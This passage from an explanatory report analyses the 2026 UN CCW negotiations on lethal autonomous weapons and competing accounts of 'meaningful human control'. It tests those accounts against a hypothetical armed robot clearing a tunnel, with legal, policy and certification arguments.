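Türkiye's delegate, by contrast, said just before the report's adoption that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also said that they do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the word "must" only as far as its existing obligations go. It added that paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, allows autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection within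 limits a person has already authorised.

Russia took a similar position at the preparatory meeting a week later. Its delegate called human control an important element of complying with IHL, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. A government can therefore support "human control" in Geneva without accepting that others may judge whether its control is sufficient.

### What disappeared on the last day

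Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required LAWS to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct what led to a strike, and explainability means that people can give reasons for what the system did. An engineer would have found this the most useful provision, because a test team can check each property once someone has set a standard for it.

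One of the most disputed parts of the draft used concepts that some delegations did not regard as agreed terms of international humanitarian law. In den Bosch acknowledged this when he presented a revised draft at a session on 3 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had added an explanation of what each concept meant in this context. He had also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful lethal autonomous weapons systems, so several later paragraphs moved up by one. Most of the first delegations to speak could accept the revised draft. Canada and Brazil called it a "landing zone", while Switzerland warned that further deletions could jeopardise the whole package.

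American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text during the final 15 hours, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). They removed the demand that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) adds that they removed ethical considerations, and that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting where smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

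The newspaper relied on three people who knew about the talks and on documents it had seen. Austria's public statement at the preparatory meeting supports the outline of the story, although it named no country. Its delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's own directive contains several provisions like those that American diplomats helped to remove. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, Tan reports.

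The adopted report keeps a good deal of the earlier text. It calls for a responsible human chain of command and for suitable limits on the scale, targets, duration and area of an operation. It also calls for people to be able to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible, and for states to guard against bias in data and models and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that it must also be possible to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He now spoke of "control and human judgment", as Türkiye had, so that "human" describes only "judgment".

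In a paper for the November conference, the ICRC complained that the GGE had merely reaffirmed general principles of IHL and that the final report left out a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons despite broad support for one. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also finds that the report falls short of the progress states had made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

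### NATO members on different sides

NATO's members disagree about whether those negotiations should happen. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) counts all five Nordic countries, which are NATO members, among the 42 states that declared a "need for urgent action" in September 2025. Belgium went further in November 2026 and joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a new protocol within a year.

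The United States argued in its November paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It wanted a non-binding document that states could apply at once and update as technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use them properly. Türkiye told the GGE that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

The positions of the UK and France were less clear. The UK welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support" within the CCW, but at the preparatory meeting it did not call for a treaty. France said it could accept the draft of 3 September and reminded colleagues that it was not a treaty.

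States can vote in the UN General Assembly, unlike in the CCW. On 29 October, one of the Assembly's committees voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW states to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States voted against, as did Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, had proposed negotiations on a protocol, as described by Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The main proposals differed in ambition as well as in legal form:

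| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Belgium, Austria and five others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

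Halfway through the week, a count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggested that most of the CCW's 128 members wanted binding rules, but a majority was not enough because decisions required consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up "protocol" for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. both were gone, leaving a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

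Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a non-committal process. The conference's final document, which 日本時事新聞 summarises from the adopted version, does not record who objected or why. It does show some progress, since states formally endorsed the GGE's elements from September and the group now has to write the instrument itself, not just collect elements for one.

The GGE will also consider how existing IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It next meets on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. Its 2028 report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group has to agree on that recommendation by consensus too, so any member can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

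## One armed robot judged by each account, and the criticisms each side makes

Applying each account to the same case makes their differences easier to see. The case below is adapted from a scenario about an armed ground robot in a tunnel, which appears in the proceedings of the HFM researchers' Berlin workshop and in NATO's HFM-330 report. The robot and the tunnel come from that scenario, but the other details are invented. Article 36, the ICRC, the HFM researchers and the GGE have not assessed this robot, so the verdicts are inferred from what they have written.

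### The robot and its orders

An infantry captain has to clear an old 600-metre road tunnel that enemy fighters use as a base. Villagers have sometimes sheltered there too. She has a tracked robot with a camera, a thermal sensor, a machine gun and software that classifies whatever the sensors detect. A sergeant operates it from the entrance. The radio link reaches 150 metres into the tunnel before the rock blocks it.

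The captain must decide whether to send the robot in, what limits to give it and whether to let it go beyond the reach of the radio. After that, the outcome depends on who or what decides about each shot:

- Cable case: the robot trails a fibre-optic cable, so the sergeant sees what it sees. The software marks possible fighters on her screen, and the gun fires only when she selects a person and orders the shot.
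- Rifle case: there is no cable. Past 150 metres, the robot fires by itself at anyone its software classifies as carrying a rifle. The captain has limited it to the stretch between 150 and 450 metres, to 15 minutes and to two engagements, after which the gun locks and the robot drives back.
- Vehicle case: there is no cable here either, but a surveillance drone has just filmed an armoured vehicle reversing into the tunnel. The captain fits the robot with an anti-tank rocket and sends it to destroy that vehicle within five minutes. It ignores everything else.

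### Where the accounts agree and where they part

The cable case is compatible with all four accounts. The sergeant has time to think because nobody from her own side is in the tunnel, so if a fighter shoots first she loses only the robot. She can wait, pull the robot back or call on the person to surrender. Ordinary IHL still applies, but because she selects each target, the ICRC's special limits on autonomous weapons do not, and the GGE's text probably doesn't either.

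Article 36 and the HFM researchers would examine more closely how she decides. If she fires whenever the software draws a box around somebody, she is the button-presser Article 36 warns about, and she could kill a villager because the software mistook his shovel for a rifle. The HFM dimension on understanding the system would require her display to show how reliable the classification is.

The accounts disagree about the rifle case. Article 36 and the ICRC would both prohibit the robot because it targets people. Its target profile includes a wounded fighter with a rifle beside him, and a man who has raised his hands but still has a rifle on his back. Even without that prohibition, the robot would not meet the ICRC's call for human supervision, because nobody can supervise it. Article 36 also objects to a machine moving from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement, and the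 robot's two engagements could be ten minutes and 300 metres apart.

Whether the robot passes on the HFM dimensions depends on the values a project sets for them, and it could meet one project's values and fail another's. Until the robot passes 150 metres, the captain has plenty of time and choice. After that, she cannot influence it and does not know what state it is in. Prior control may still count if she and the designers have allowed for contingencies such as surrender, and if she has good enough information about who is likely to be inside.

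The GGE's July 2026 draft might allow the rifle case. The captain has limited the targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and the robot cannot change its mission. The lock on the gun is enough to satisfy the measure on deactivation, which joins its options with "and/or". The main legal obstacle is the potential harm to the villagers. If the captain cannot anticipate and limit that harm as IHL requires, the draft prohibits the attack. Under the report that the GGE adopted in September, people should be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and stopping it through that much rock isn't feasible.

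Article 36 and the ICRC differ on the vehicle case. Article 36's elements would probably permit the attack, because the captain has judged one military objective on fresh information and ordered the attack deliberately, and that information has little time to go out of date in five minutes. The armoured vehicle also meets the ICRC's restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. But the ICRC calls for both supervision and the ability to intervene, and nobody could stop the robot if villagers gathered around the vehicle.

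| Account | Cable case | Rifle case | Vehicle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Acceptable if the sergeant really judges each shot | Prohibited: targets people | Probably acceptable for a few minutes |
| ICRC | Acceptable under ordinary IHL | Prohibited: targets people | Not acceptable without supervision and a way to intervene |
| HFM six dimensions | Can meet the requirements | Depends on the values in the brackets | Depends on the values, but easier to meet |
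| GGE texts of 2026 | Probably outside their scope | Possibly lawful if the captain can anticipate and limit the effects | Possibly outside their scope, because she chose the specific target |

The vehicle case shows that the scope of the UN text matters as much as its measures. If the captain's choice of a specific target puts the attack outside that scope, the measures on deactivation and mission parameters do not apply, even though nobody can reach the robot.

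### The complaint that nobody can test "meaningful"

Human factors researchers object first to the term "meaningful human control" itself. Boardman and McNeish report the concern that it is too ambiguous to serve as a tool for policy or law, and that it lacks the unifying theory it would need to do so. They add that several states in the GGE share this concern. To show how varied the vocabulary has become, they give a non-exhaustive list of nine modifiers, from "maintaining" to "context appropriate", and nine nouns, from "participation" to "agency".

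They cite the lawyer Jonathan Kwik for the charge that the term is ambiguous, but he did not conclude that states should drop it. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he surveyed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and combined the features that the proposals shared into one framework. It has five elements: awareness, weaponeering (roughly, matching the weapon and its settings to the target), control of the context, prediction and accountability. His sources included Article 36's papers and the HFM paper by Boardman and Butcher.

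Kwik also explains that awareness informs the choice of weapon and the control of the context, and that awareness and context control together make prediction possible. He describes three ways awareness can fail, all of which could happen to the sergeant even with the cable connected. She might not understand how the software classifies people, trust it too much, or know too little about the tunnel to intervene correctly.

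That is a good answer to the claim that the term has no content, but only a partial answer to the claim that nobody can test it, because someone still has to decide how much awareness is enough.

Article 36 defends leaving the term open as a way to structure negotiation. Governments that disagree about how much control to require can still agree that control is the subject, and then argue about information, timing and accountability. If they had needed to agree on a measurable standard first, the talks might never have started. A minister can also understand the idea without knowing how a target classifier works.

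This openness is a drawback because states now read the phrase in different ways. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes one reading as an operational test that keeps human agency first in decisions. On a more legalistic reading, human control is a way of complying with international law and places no fundamental restriction on developing autonomous weapons. Türkiye in effect endorsed the second reading in September. That reading gives campaigners much less than the shared wording suggests.

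### Loops, speed and "killer robots"

Diplomats and journalists often ask whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Boardman and McNeish accept that the image is clear but think it oversimplifies the relationships involved. The rifle case supports their view. The sergeant is on the loop for 150 metres and out of it for the next 300, yet much of what the robot does there depends on the captain who set the limits, the engineers who chose the images used to train the software to recognise rifles, and whoever decided that the unit needed no cable.

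This criticism applies more to the slogan than to the main humanitarian accounts. Article 36's elements concern information and timing as well as intervention, and the ICRC's limits on targets, time and area are set before the robot moves. Lawyers still need to identify which of these contributors decided on the attack.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, took the point further in a keynote to the Berlin workshop. She argued that below some level no person can intervene in what a system does, so certification should cover the human–machine team. In the tunnel example, this could mean testing the captain, the sergeant and the robot together in mock tunnels, with actors as fighters and villagers, and approving them only for the conditions in which they did well.

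Certification could be stricter than it sounds, since a certifier with the power to refuse could keep the robot out of any tunnel where civilians might be sheltering. But a certificate covers a type of situation, so the captain cannot learn from it who is in this tunnel today. Article 36 argues that the law requires a person to make that judgement for each attack.

A later HFM symposium was more dismissive of the weapons debate. According to its summary, NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the meeting aimed to separate perceived problems, "such as the fear of 'killer robots'", from the real challenges of speed and complexity in modern warfare. The symposium also covered influence operations and access to social media data, which partly explains why armed robots seemed less pressing. The 180 participants, from 28 countries, worried that the pace of technology would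 push human factors aside, and the summary recommends developing robust measures of meaningful human control.

The contrast doesn't hold up well as a judgement on weapons. Unpredictable effects and lack of time are central to the ICRC's case, so the humanitarian side already worries about complexity and speed. Not every danger comes from speed, either. In the rifle case, the robot may be moving at walking pace, and the problem is that nobody can see what its sensors detect.

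Some researchers who work on designing for human control take the fear of autonomous weapons more seriously. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute begins with a 2021 UN report suggesting that a drone in Libya's civil war may have chosen its targets, members of a militia, entirely by itself. The researchers treat this as a reason to develop methods of analysis, design and evaluation.

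### How much control is left when the gun fires

Article 36, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots do not appear to have published any direct criticism of the HFM reports, although the two communities do meet. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, lists an ICRC speaker alongside Jurriaan van Diggelen, a member of the HFM-330 group, at a session on military decision-support software. The objections that matter most to the HFM work come from people writing about planning and design in general.

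Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They find it too permissive because it offers little help with dynamic targeting, where forces pursue targets of opportunity that turn up during an operation. It can also leave a weapon free of human restraint after deployment, which they consider deeply problematic among civilians. Both concerns apply to the rifle case, since the captain does not know whom the robot will meet and villagers may be among them.

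The lifecycle approach is open to a similar objection. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a framework by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues that divides oversight into three layers (governance, socio-technical and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). Six of its nine boxes cover the periods before and after deployment. An army could fill those six with legal reviews, training, tests and incident analysis and still have nobody watching when a man in the tunnel raises his hands.

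The HFM researchers can reply that the earlier stages are meant to make control during use possible, and that a live link is sometimes unavailable whatever the rules require. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this position on philosophical grounds. He points out that some accounts of meaningful human control imply that nobody may ever use an autonomous system fully autonomously. In his view, people can establish control without overseeing the system while it operates, by setting parameters of use, limiting where they deploy it and linking each deployment to a discrete human decision.

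Wood's last condition brings him closer to Article 36. In the vehicle case, one decision covers one known target, but in the rifle case it covers up to two engagements with people nobody has identified, and it is much less clear that the captain has decided to attack either of them. Wood and Article 36 then disagree about how much a single decision can cover, which is also the unresolved problem with Article 36's use of the word "attack".

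The Lieber Institute article quotes a possible test from two other authors, which is that a system's behaviour should vary with a human agent's moral reasons for acting or holding back. Suppose the captain would want the robot to spare anyone who surrenders. If its designers have built it to recognise raised hands and hold fire, its behaviour follows her reasons to that extent, even out of radio contact. Otherwise, her wishes make no difference past 150 metres. The test therefore allows for prior control, but only in situations that someone has foreseen, and surrender is only one of many.

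Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the opposite extreme, a uniform rule of control for every autonomous weapon and every use, as too restrictive. Their objection therefore doesn't demand a live operator everywhere, and by their reasoning the vehicle case could deserve a different answer from the rifle case.

### Who decides what "[sufficient]" means

Daniele Amoroso, the international lawyer who wrote that paper with Tamburrini, also gave a keynote at the Berlin workshop, so the HFM researchers heard from a critic at their own event. He argued that control is first a normative question, in that people must decide what they owe to those a weapon may kill before engineers can work out how to provide it.

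This matters most for the bracketed terms in the HFM requirements. For example, users must be able to predict the robot's behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]", and each project decides what accuracy is sufficient.

Suppose a test team builds a mock tunnel and asks trained operators to predict whether the robot will fire at each person in it. They are right about 98% of the people. The robot passes in a project that set the bracketed figure in its requirement at 95%, but fails in one that set it at 99.5%, although the two requirements are otherwise worded the same.

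Now put ten villagers in the real tunnel, and assume that the operators expect the robot to spare them all and that its errors are independent. The chance that it fires at one or more of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

With an accuracy of 99.5%, the chance of shooting at a villager would be about 5%, and with 95% it would be about 40%. A trial can show that the operators are right 98% of the time, but not whether the resulting 18% chance is acceptable or whether clearing the tunnel is worth that risk. Under the law on proportionality, a commander has to weigh such things in the circumstances of the attack, but the law contains no percentage that a project could copy into its specification.

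A defence ministry's project team would normally choose the figure, with advice from lawyers, users and the manufacturer. These people may be conscientious, but they also want to deliver the robot on time and within budget. If the robot reaches only 98%, they can improve it, restrict its use or lower the figure, and the example requirements don't prevent them from lowering it.

For the same reason, a design standard does not by itself forbid anything. A "SHALL" requirement binds only projects that have adopted it, and a state that has never adopted it breaks no rule. The HFM reports lack the express legal prohibition that Human Rights Watch calls for, although its call concerns weapons in general and not those reports. Governments can add a prohibition. In its 2022 policy, which Boardman and McNeish quote, the British defence ministry opposes creating or using systems without "meaningful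 and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". But a later government could change that policy, and it does not bind other countries.

The HFM side's strong reply is that a legal rule also needs a test of compliance. Under the ICRC's condition that a person must be able to intervene in time, somebody has to decide whether the sergeant's four seconds are enough, and measuring how long trained operators take is a better basis for that decision than a lawyer's guess. A treaty that only repeated the word "meaningful" would not help the sergeant. The researchers in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary say that the principle of human control will be effective only with more detailed standards for analysis, design and evaluation.

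Boardman and McNeish write that national and international regulation "should set norms and expectations for human control", and they include legal and ethical review in testing, so they do not want engineers to settle everything either. This suggests a sensible division of work in which public authorities set the minimum and project teams show that they meet it. It would also answer much of Amoroso's objection, because the normative decision would come first.

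Governments have not yet agreed on that minimum in Geneva, however, so each ministry sets its own for the weapons it wants to buy. Cummings's proposed certification could reduce this conflict of interest if the certifier were independent of the project, as aviation regulators are meant to be of aircraft manufacturers. Much would then depend on whether the certifier could refuse a robot that the army urgently wanted.
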